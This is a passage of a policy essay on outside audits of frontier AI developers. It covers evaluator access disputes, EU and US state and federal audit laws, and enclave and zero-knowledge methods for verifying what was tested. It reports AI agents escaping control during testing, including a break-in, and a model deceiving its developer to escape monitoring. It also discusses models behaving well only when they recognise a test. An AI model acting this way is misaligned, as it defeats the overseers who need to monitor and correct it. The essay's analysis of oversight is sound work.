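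OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions. So the pressure that the theory predicts affected the report, although the investigators stood by their findings. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR three months later.

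### What the record leaves out

Nearly all of these cases involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which attract most of the criticism partly because they have promised the most. Comparing promises with conduct can make the most open companies look the least reliable, because a developer that never promises employee-like access cannot fall short of it.

Outsiders also have to judge most of these promises without seeing the contracts, relying on announcements, evaluators' disclosures and the one contract that Reuters saw. Withholding Mythos 5.1 was a breach if Anthropic's agreement with the UK institute covered every major release, but not if it covered only some models. An American request might also have excused Anthropic.

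The largest gap concerns refusals that neither side reported. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the models it has evaluated and marks whether the developer took part. Only the entries for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen are marked as having no company involvement. The list has no entry between November 2025 and June 2026, although METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 during that time and ran its pilot with four companies. METR may have been too busy for other evaluations, or a developer may have turned it down, but a list of completed evaluations doesn't show which.

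Unreported refusals could distort the record. Suppose evaluators make 20 requests and developers grant 10. If all 10 approvals become public but only 2 of the 10 refusals do, outsiders would see 10 promises kept and 2 broken, and conclude that developers cooperate 83% of the time instead of 50%.

News coverage can also distort the record in the opposite direction, because the press usually reports disputes and rarely reports tests that go smoothly. For example, the public has heard about few of CAISI's evaluations. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how promises can fail than of how often developers keep them.

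## Laws that compel audits and access

Nobody had the authority to decide which records Apollo needed, so Apollo and OpenAI could argue about it in public. A statute can give someone that authority and penalize refusal. It can also set how often audits happen, so that a regulator can't skip the ones it expects to find nothing. Among the laws and bills below, only Illinois's law already requires developers to have regular outside audits, and the first are not due until 2028.

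### Access on the European Commission's demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents don't settle whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It may appoint independent experts for this, so the developer does not choose who tests its model. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

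The Act has no timetable for these evaluations. Regular outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The developer picks the evaluator, as in the private contracts. The developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to another it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is worrying because a developer that offers two weeks of access and insists on approving the report may well find nobody suitable. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

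### California and New York: disclosure without audits

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for false statements or missing documents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same template, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that such laws rely on documents that developers write themselves.

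SB 53 requires each model report to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. But the rule makes it harder to end an evaluation quietly, because a developer that let an evaluator start testing a model and then withdrew would have trouble describing the evaluator's involvement truthfully without mentioning the withdrawal. The rule would not have covered METR's pilot with four companies, which was not tied to any model release.

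Two California bills address auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about them. Neither bill would require developers to grant auditors access, although SB 813 would give developers an incentive to do so.

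### Illinois: an audit every year

SB 315, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

Under the engrossed Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. This is the same weak test as in the evaluators' open letter.

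The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The access clause does not mention models, computer systems or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wants these would have to argue that they count as materials.

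The audit covers whether the developer obeyed the Act, including whether it followed its own safety framework. As with the White House Accord, a developer can pass by following a weak framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, explaining each redaction where it can safely do so. The state receives the same redacted copy, so officials who suspect that a developer has cut too much would have to judge the redactions without reading the missing passages, unless they obtain the full report through a lawsuit.

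### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that would fix several of these weaknesses. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but with timely access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents. The developer would also have to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

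The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of their models outweigh the risk of catastrophe. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft before officials saw it. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access, which would make Apollo's "meta-transparency" a legal duty.

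Under the bill, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. Officials may also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as engineers repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and the bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

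| Law or bill | Who gets access | Who chooses the auditor | What the developer must publish | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts | The Commission | A summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No outsider | No audit | Framework; report on each model | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
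| New York RAISE Act | No outsider | No audit | Framework; report on each model | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor | The developer | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest developers | The developer | As in Illinois, plus the verifier's redacted reports | $10 million per violation per day for defying a suspension order; otherwise $1 million | Audits a year after enactment |

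### Fines compared with a delayed release

Under the deterrence condition, the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss must at least equal the gain from lying. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue hides a test result that would have delayed a release by a month. If the delay would have cost 1% of that revenue, the developer gains $100 million by hiding the result.

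The Illinois fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, a hundredth of that gain. Even if the audit were certain to expose the lie, the law could deter this developer only if exposure cost it about another $99 million in lost customers and lawsuits. The smallest company that the audit rule covers earns about $1.4 million a day. A developer could also skip its first audit and pay the fine, which is at most roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost.

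The European fine could reach $300 million for the same company. That would be enough to deter the lie if the Commission had at least a one-in-three chance of catching it and imposed the full amount. However, the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and may well impose less.

The FRONTIER Act's daily fines work best against open refusals. A developer that shut out its verifier for 100 days could owe $100 million, and everyone involved would know of the violation from the first day. Hiding a test result is harder to penalize this way, because a court would first have to decide whether the violation continues for as long as the result stays hidden. If it does, a year of concealment could bring a fine of $365 million, and a 27% chance of discovery would be enough to make the expected fine about $100 million.

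The threat of a stopped release may matter more than any of these fines. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. In the example, that suspension would cost the developer $150 million. Disobeying the order could bring a further fine of up to $10 million a day. But a regulator could hardly use this power against a developer that merely withheld a file.

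### What the regulator has to do

Regulators can break their commitments by doing too little or too much. Illinois's annual audit partly addresses the first problem. The law sets the schedule and the developer pays, so officials cannot save money by cancelling audits of companies they believe to be honest. What happens after the audit is up to officials. Only the attorney general can sue, and nobody has to respond to an audit report by a set date. From 2029, a state agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of safety incidents, with the companies' names removed.

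The Commission has even more discretion, since it may evaluate a model but never has to. It resembles the regulator in the theory of auditing without commitment, and European developers have reason to wonder how often it will find an evaluation worthwhile.

The FRONTIER Act sets more deadlines. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules and 30 days to decide a dispute over a redaction, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether there are enough independent verifiers. But the most important duty, which requires the largest developers to have a verifier, would not begin until a year after the government first licensed one able to take clients. An administration that disliked the law could block that duty by licensing nobody, leaving only the simpler compliance audits.

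The bill is better at stopping officials from doing too much. Suspensions expire after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and the Secretary has to justify them if the developer asks for a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Illinois protects developers by exempting incident reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests. This makes it safer to tell the state about a fault, although the attorney general can still use the report in a lawsuit.

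### Employees who speak to outsiders

Illinois forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the Act. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. They may report to the state, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and SB 53 lists much the same recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update.

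SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so speaking to METR would not in itself have qualified. Korbak's internal warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents come closer to qualifying. To rely on them, he would have to show that they concerned a danger of the required severity and that OpenAI dismissed him because of them, which OpenAI denies.

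Legislators could close this gap by adding to the list any auditor or evaluator working under an access agreement. The developer already trusts these people with confidential information, so the extra risk of leaks would be small. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no whistleblower protection, although the Act would replace parts of state laws that include it.

### The first enforcement steps

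California was the first to go to court, and it used older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law. SB 53 probably would have been little help. Like the Illinois law, it makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, or if the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement of death or injury.

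Bonta's office had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, a public authority learned in under seven weeks that about two-thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record, a gap no evaluator had reported.

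The subpoena was less successful at obtaining the details. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet tested either account.

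The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. To reach $100 million, a court would have to find 20,000 violations by each entity, which is conceivable only if the court counts each person a misleading statement reached as a separate violation. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, which is a more serious threat than the penalties.

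At the federal level, Reuters reported on 30 September that an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can compel companies to produce documents in such an inquiry, but the public may learn little if it ends without a case. The AI Act also does not oblige the European Commission to announce that it has sent an information request under Article 91, although the request must state its purpose and a deadline. Companies may therefore know much better than the public whether the new powers are in use.

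### Weak auditors, security and cost

Critics of compulsory audits doubt that anyone is ready to do them. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Firms that know how to check paperwork could take most of the work and produce findings like those of the Indonesian auditors, who found many missing receipts and almost no provable theft. One reply is that a guaranteed market will attract better auditors before 2028. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's method of licensing verifiers to writing technical standards into law, because good practice will keep changing.

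Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed one. The threat of losing a licence helps only after a verified model's safeguards have visibly failed, when the harm may already be done. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act has the government assign auditors, which is a missed opportunity.

Illinois addresses the security objection by letting developers keep documents on site, but a ban on taking notes would make it hard for an auditor to prove anything later. The FRONTIER Act strikes a better balance for its verifiers because it allows only "reasonable" security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

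The cost to small firms is the weakest of the three objections. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers, and the FRONTIER Act requires audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. These limits may exempt too many developers, because both laws also require substantial revenue. A well-funded laboratory that trained a dangerous model but sold nothing would not have to be audited.

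Large developers have a stronger complaint about overlapping rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork of state duties, in which developers have 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California. Illinois partly addresses this because it can accept compliance with an equally strict federal law. The federal bill would instead override the state laws on audits and incident reports. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory audits, which is understandable because a law would put the same costs on its rivals.

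### What only enforcement can settle

It is not yet clear how courts will interpret the central phrases. "Materials reasonably necessary" might include training logs and a copy of the model without safeguards, or only policy documents. It is also unclear whether a developer breaches the audit duty if it hires an auditor but refuses most of what the auditor asks for, because the Illinois penalty clause does not list withholding access as a separate violation.

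Officials also may not use the powers a statute gives them. Gujarat's audit law let the regulator close plants and dismiss auditors, but for years the audit reports were still mostly false. In Illinois, Congress could override the law before the first audit even takes place. In September the FRONTIER Act was waiting in a House committee, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

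If the Illinois law survives, it will have a loophole because it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must hire an auditor every year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report.

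## Technical methods for proving what was audited

An auditor with full legal access can still test a different model from the one customers use. Suppose a developer submits a model that went through careful safety training, gets a clean report, and then serves customers another model that skipped some of that training and costs less to run. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) points out that cost gives providers a motive for such a swap. It could also happen by mistake, if staff deployed the wrong file.

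Engineers can tie an audit to one particular model with hashes, secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

### Fixing a model or a test plan in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single number in the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer that publishes the hash of a file makes what cryptographers call a commitment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets someone reveal the data later and prove that it has not changed. Economists use "commitment" more broadly, whereas a cryptographic commitment binds the developer only to a file and not to any future action.

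To fix a model version, the developer and the evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Before testing starts, the developer computes the hash of A's weights and publishes it.
2. The evaluator tests the model and gives the hash in its report.
3. Later, someone with access to the servers that answer customers computes the hash of the weights there and compares the two.

Publishing a hash takes very little work, but legitimate changes also alter the hash. If the developer fixes a fault or rounds the weights to make the model run faster, it has to publish a new hash and explain the change. The commitment should also cover the model's standing instructions and the classifiers that block harmful requests, since both affect what customers get.

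An evaluator can commit to its test plan in the same way. It writes down the tests, the number of attempts and the pass mark, adds a long random string, and publishes the hash of the document. Without the random string, the developer could guess likely plans and compare their hashes with the published one. After testing, the evaluator publishes the plan and the string. If the plan set the permitted failure rate at 2%, nobody can later claim that it was 5%. deVadoss's sealed audit relies on a similar advance record of which interactions will count.

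Hashes could also help investigators check logs, such as the OpenAI transcripts in which METR and Redwood found gaps. If a developer published a hash of each day's full log, investigators could confirm that the log they later received was unchanged, but not that it had recorded everything.

### Running a private test on a private model

A hash identifies the model but does not show who tested it or what the result was. In an ordinary evaluation, either the evaluator sends the developer its questions, which the developer might later train on, or the developer hands over the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially badly.

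A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use this to run a test:

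1. One party starts an enclave, usually in a cloud data centre.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. Both parties compare the list with the software they expect. Each party's request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can answer it with an old list.
3. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run. If a party keeps some of its code hidden, a program confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out.
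5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they have agreed on.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first trial of this method by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for it. OpenMined ran the trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

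In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot using confidential model weights and test questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private questions on the same model. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

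Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. They also acknowledge how much the pilot still depended on Google. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the list of hashes. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, but AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its hash. The pilot replaced much of the trust that evaluators previously placed in contracts, but a reader who suspected Google of cheating would still have grounds for doubt.

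### Numbers from the prototypes

| Model | Method | Speed | What the run demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters (2024) | Zero-knowledge proof | 46 minutes to prove one output, 2.7 seconds to check it | Weights with a given hash produced a given output |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, with rounded weights (2025) | Enclave without a GPU | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU | A given model and a given test produced a given score |
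| GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters (2026) | Enclave with eight GPUs | 6.7% slower for ordinary use, 33.4% slower when reading internal signals | An evaluator can study a large model's internals inside an enclave |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size not public (2026) | Enclave with one GPU | Not measured; the paper cites a general figure of under 5% | Two organisations can test a private model on private questions |

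The Llama figures come from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Running the model in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Much of the difference comes from using ordinary processors, which cost $2.61 even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

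The GLM-5.1 test suggests that the slowdown has shrunk much further. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the test on Tinfoil's platform. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results on Tinfoil's own blog, and the company had an interest in good numbers. According to the post, encryption slows the traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but hardly affects the GPUs' own calculations. Reading a model's internal signals slows down more because the software used for it sends the GPUs many separate instructions instead of one recorded sequence. A better design could probably remove some of that delay.

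Security may have replaced speed as the main obstacle to using enclaves. Every enclave depends on the chip's manufacturer, and the software around the chip can have faults. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in a WhatsApp service that uses enclaves, eight of them serious enough to let attackers get around the privacy protections. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' chips so that readers can choose which signature to believe, but a fault in any one enclave could then leak the weights and the questions.

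### Proving a score with mathematics alone

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The developer of Model A could prove its test score in these steps:

1. It converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations that link each question, the weights and the answer, and it publishes a hash of the weights.
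2. It runs the model on each test question and records the answer.
3. For each answer, it computes a short proof that it knows weights that match the hash and satisfy all the equations.
4. It combines the proofs into one for the overall score, which anyone can check.

According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor of a language model in such a scheme would see the model's architecture, the test sequences, the commitment to the weights and the claimed value. The weights and the model's intermediate calculations stay secret.

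These proofs don't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but they take a lot of computing. At the speed in the table, a test of 500 questions with one-word answers would take a single machine about 16 days, even for a model about three million times smaller than GLM-5.1. Longer answers would take more time because each token needs its own proof. South and colleagues said in 2024 that their system was too slow for frontier models, and a year later Schnabl and colleagues described it as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave.

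With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer has to run the test itself, so it sees the questions. These proofs therefore suit public tests, while enclaves are better for questions the evaluator wants to reuse.

### Which method would expose the swap

If the developer has published only A's hash, customers who receive answers from B won't notice, because they can't see the weights. An embedded evaluator or an inspector could check the servers. If the developer ran B on a tenth of them, checking 44 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one running B.

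Running the audit in an enclave proves that the score belongs to A, but not that customers receive A. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the deployed model in an enclave too. The enclave downloads the audit record from a public log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the two don't match. If they match, it signs each answer together with the audit score. The developer could still run B on an ordinary server, but B's answers would have no valid signature, and any customer whose software checks signatures would notice.

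A weakness of their design is that it lets a developer audit a smaller copy of the model, with rounded weights, and use the result to vouch for the full version. The record proves that the copy came from the full model but not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the rounded copy answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in other settings.

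With zero-knowledge proofs, a customer could challenge a particular answer, and the developer would have to prove that A's weights can produce it. South and colleagues note that the developer can answer customers at once and compute the proof later, so challenges need not slow the service. But a challenge won't expose the swap if A would have given the same answer as B, so customers should challenge answers that look wrong. For now, the method is practical only for small models because the proofs take so much computation.

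### Checking without exposing secrets

Harack and colleagues, whose survey covers treaties between states, describe a trade-off between transparency and security that also applies to companies. Inspectors need information to confirm that a party has kept an agreement, but the same information may expose unrelated secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that inspections would expose his security services. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to look into the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

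A check that revealed only whether a developer complied would avoid the trade-off. Enclaves come closer to this than on-site inspection does, which weakens a developer's main excuse for refusing deep access. In the earlier disclosure example, a developer that lost 10 points by disclosing stayed silent if its score was below 20. If an enclave cut that loss to 2 points, only developers with scores below 4 would stay silent.

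Technical methods can also help with audits of training data. In a demonstration described in *third party evals*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI worked with OpenMined to let outsiders query a private training dataset without giving them access to the sensitive data.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both parties would build, inspect and guard, so that the audit does not rely on one side's computers, as the Gemini pilot relied on Google's. The developer's machines would publish hashes of their computations. The developer would later reveal the underlying data inside the neutral centre, which would check that the data matched the hashes and then run the inspector's secret tests on it. Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules for data centres in this way within a few years if they made a serious effort, but not with what existed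 in 2025.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to repair. A developer that receives only a score from an enclave doesn't know which questions its model failed. The UK institute's detailed reports helped OpenAI fix its safeguards, which a bare score could not have done. An evaluator can share some of the failed questions, but it then has to write new ones for the next audit.

### What the proofs leave open

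None of these methods proves that a developer submitted every relevant model, because, as Harack and colleagues explain, it is harder to prove that nothing else exists than to prove that something does. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one frontier developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. A signed certificate for that score would still have been genuine. If the 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best score would have been about two standard deviations above the average.

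The public record of started tests suggested earlier would let readers count the missing results. For models that a developer never mentions, the best available check is to account for the developer's computing power. If a developer has 100,000 chips and can document the use of 97% of them, it has at most 3,000 left for undeclared work, unless it also has undeclared chips.

The methods also can't show that the test was a good one. South and colleagues say of their own system that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. An enclave will sign a result whether the test is trivial or demanding, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can do so inside an enclave too. If the questions are secret, outsiders can't judge them. Harack and colleagues recommend research into how to show that a private test measures what its owner claims, although they doubt that such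 methods can ever be perfect.

Enclaves also work better for audits with a fixed set of questions, because both parties have to approve the code before it runs. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Using an enclave would be much slower for the kind of work METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, where auditors decide what to try next based on what they have just found.

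A proof does not oblige anyone to publish or act on a bad result. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the party that starts the enclave can switch it off at any time, and the parties decide who receives the result. Schnabl and colleagues send every result to a public log, which makes bad results harder to hide, but their enclave would still serve a model with a poor score as long as its hash matched. A developer could agree to use software that will not load a model below a minimum score. Someone would still have to set that minimum, and the agreement would mean little if the developer could change the software on its own.
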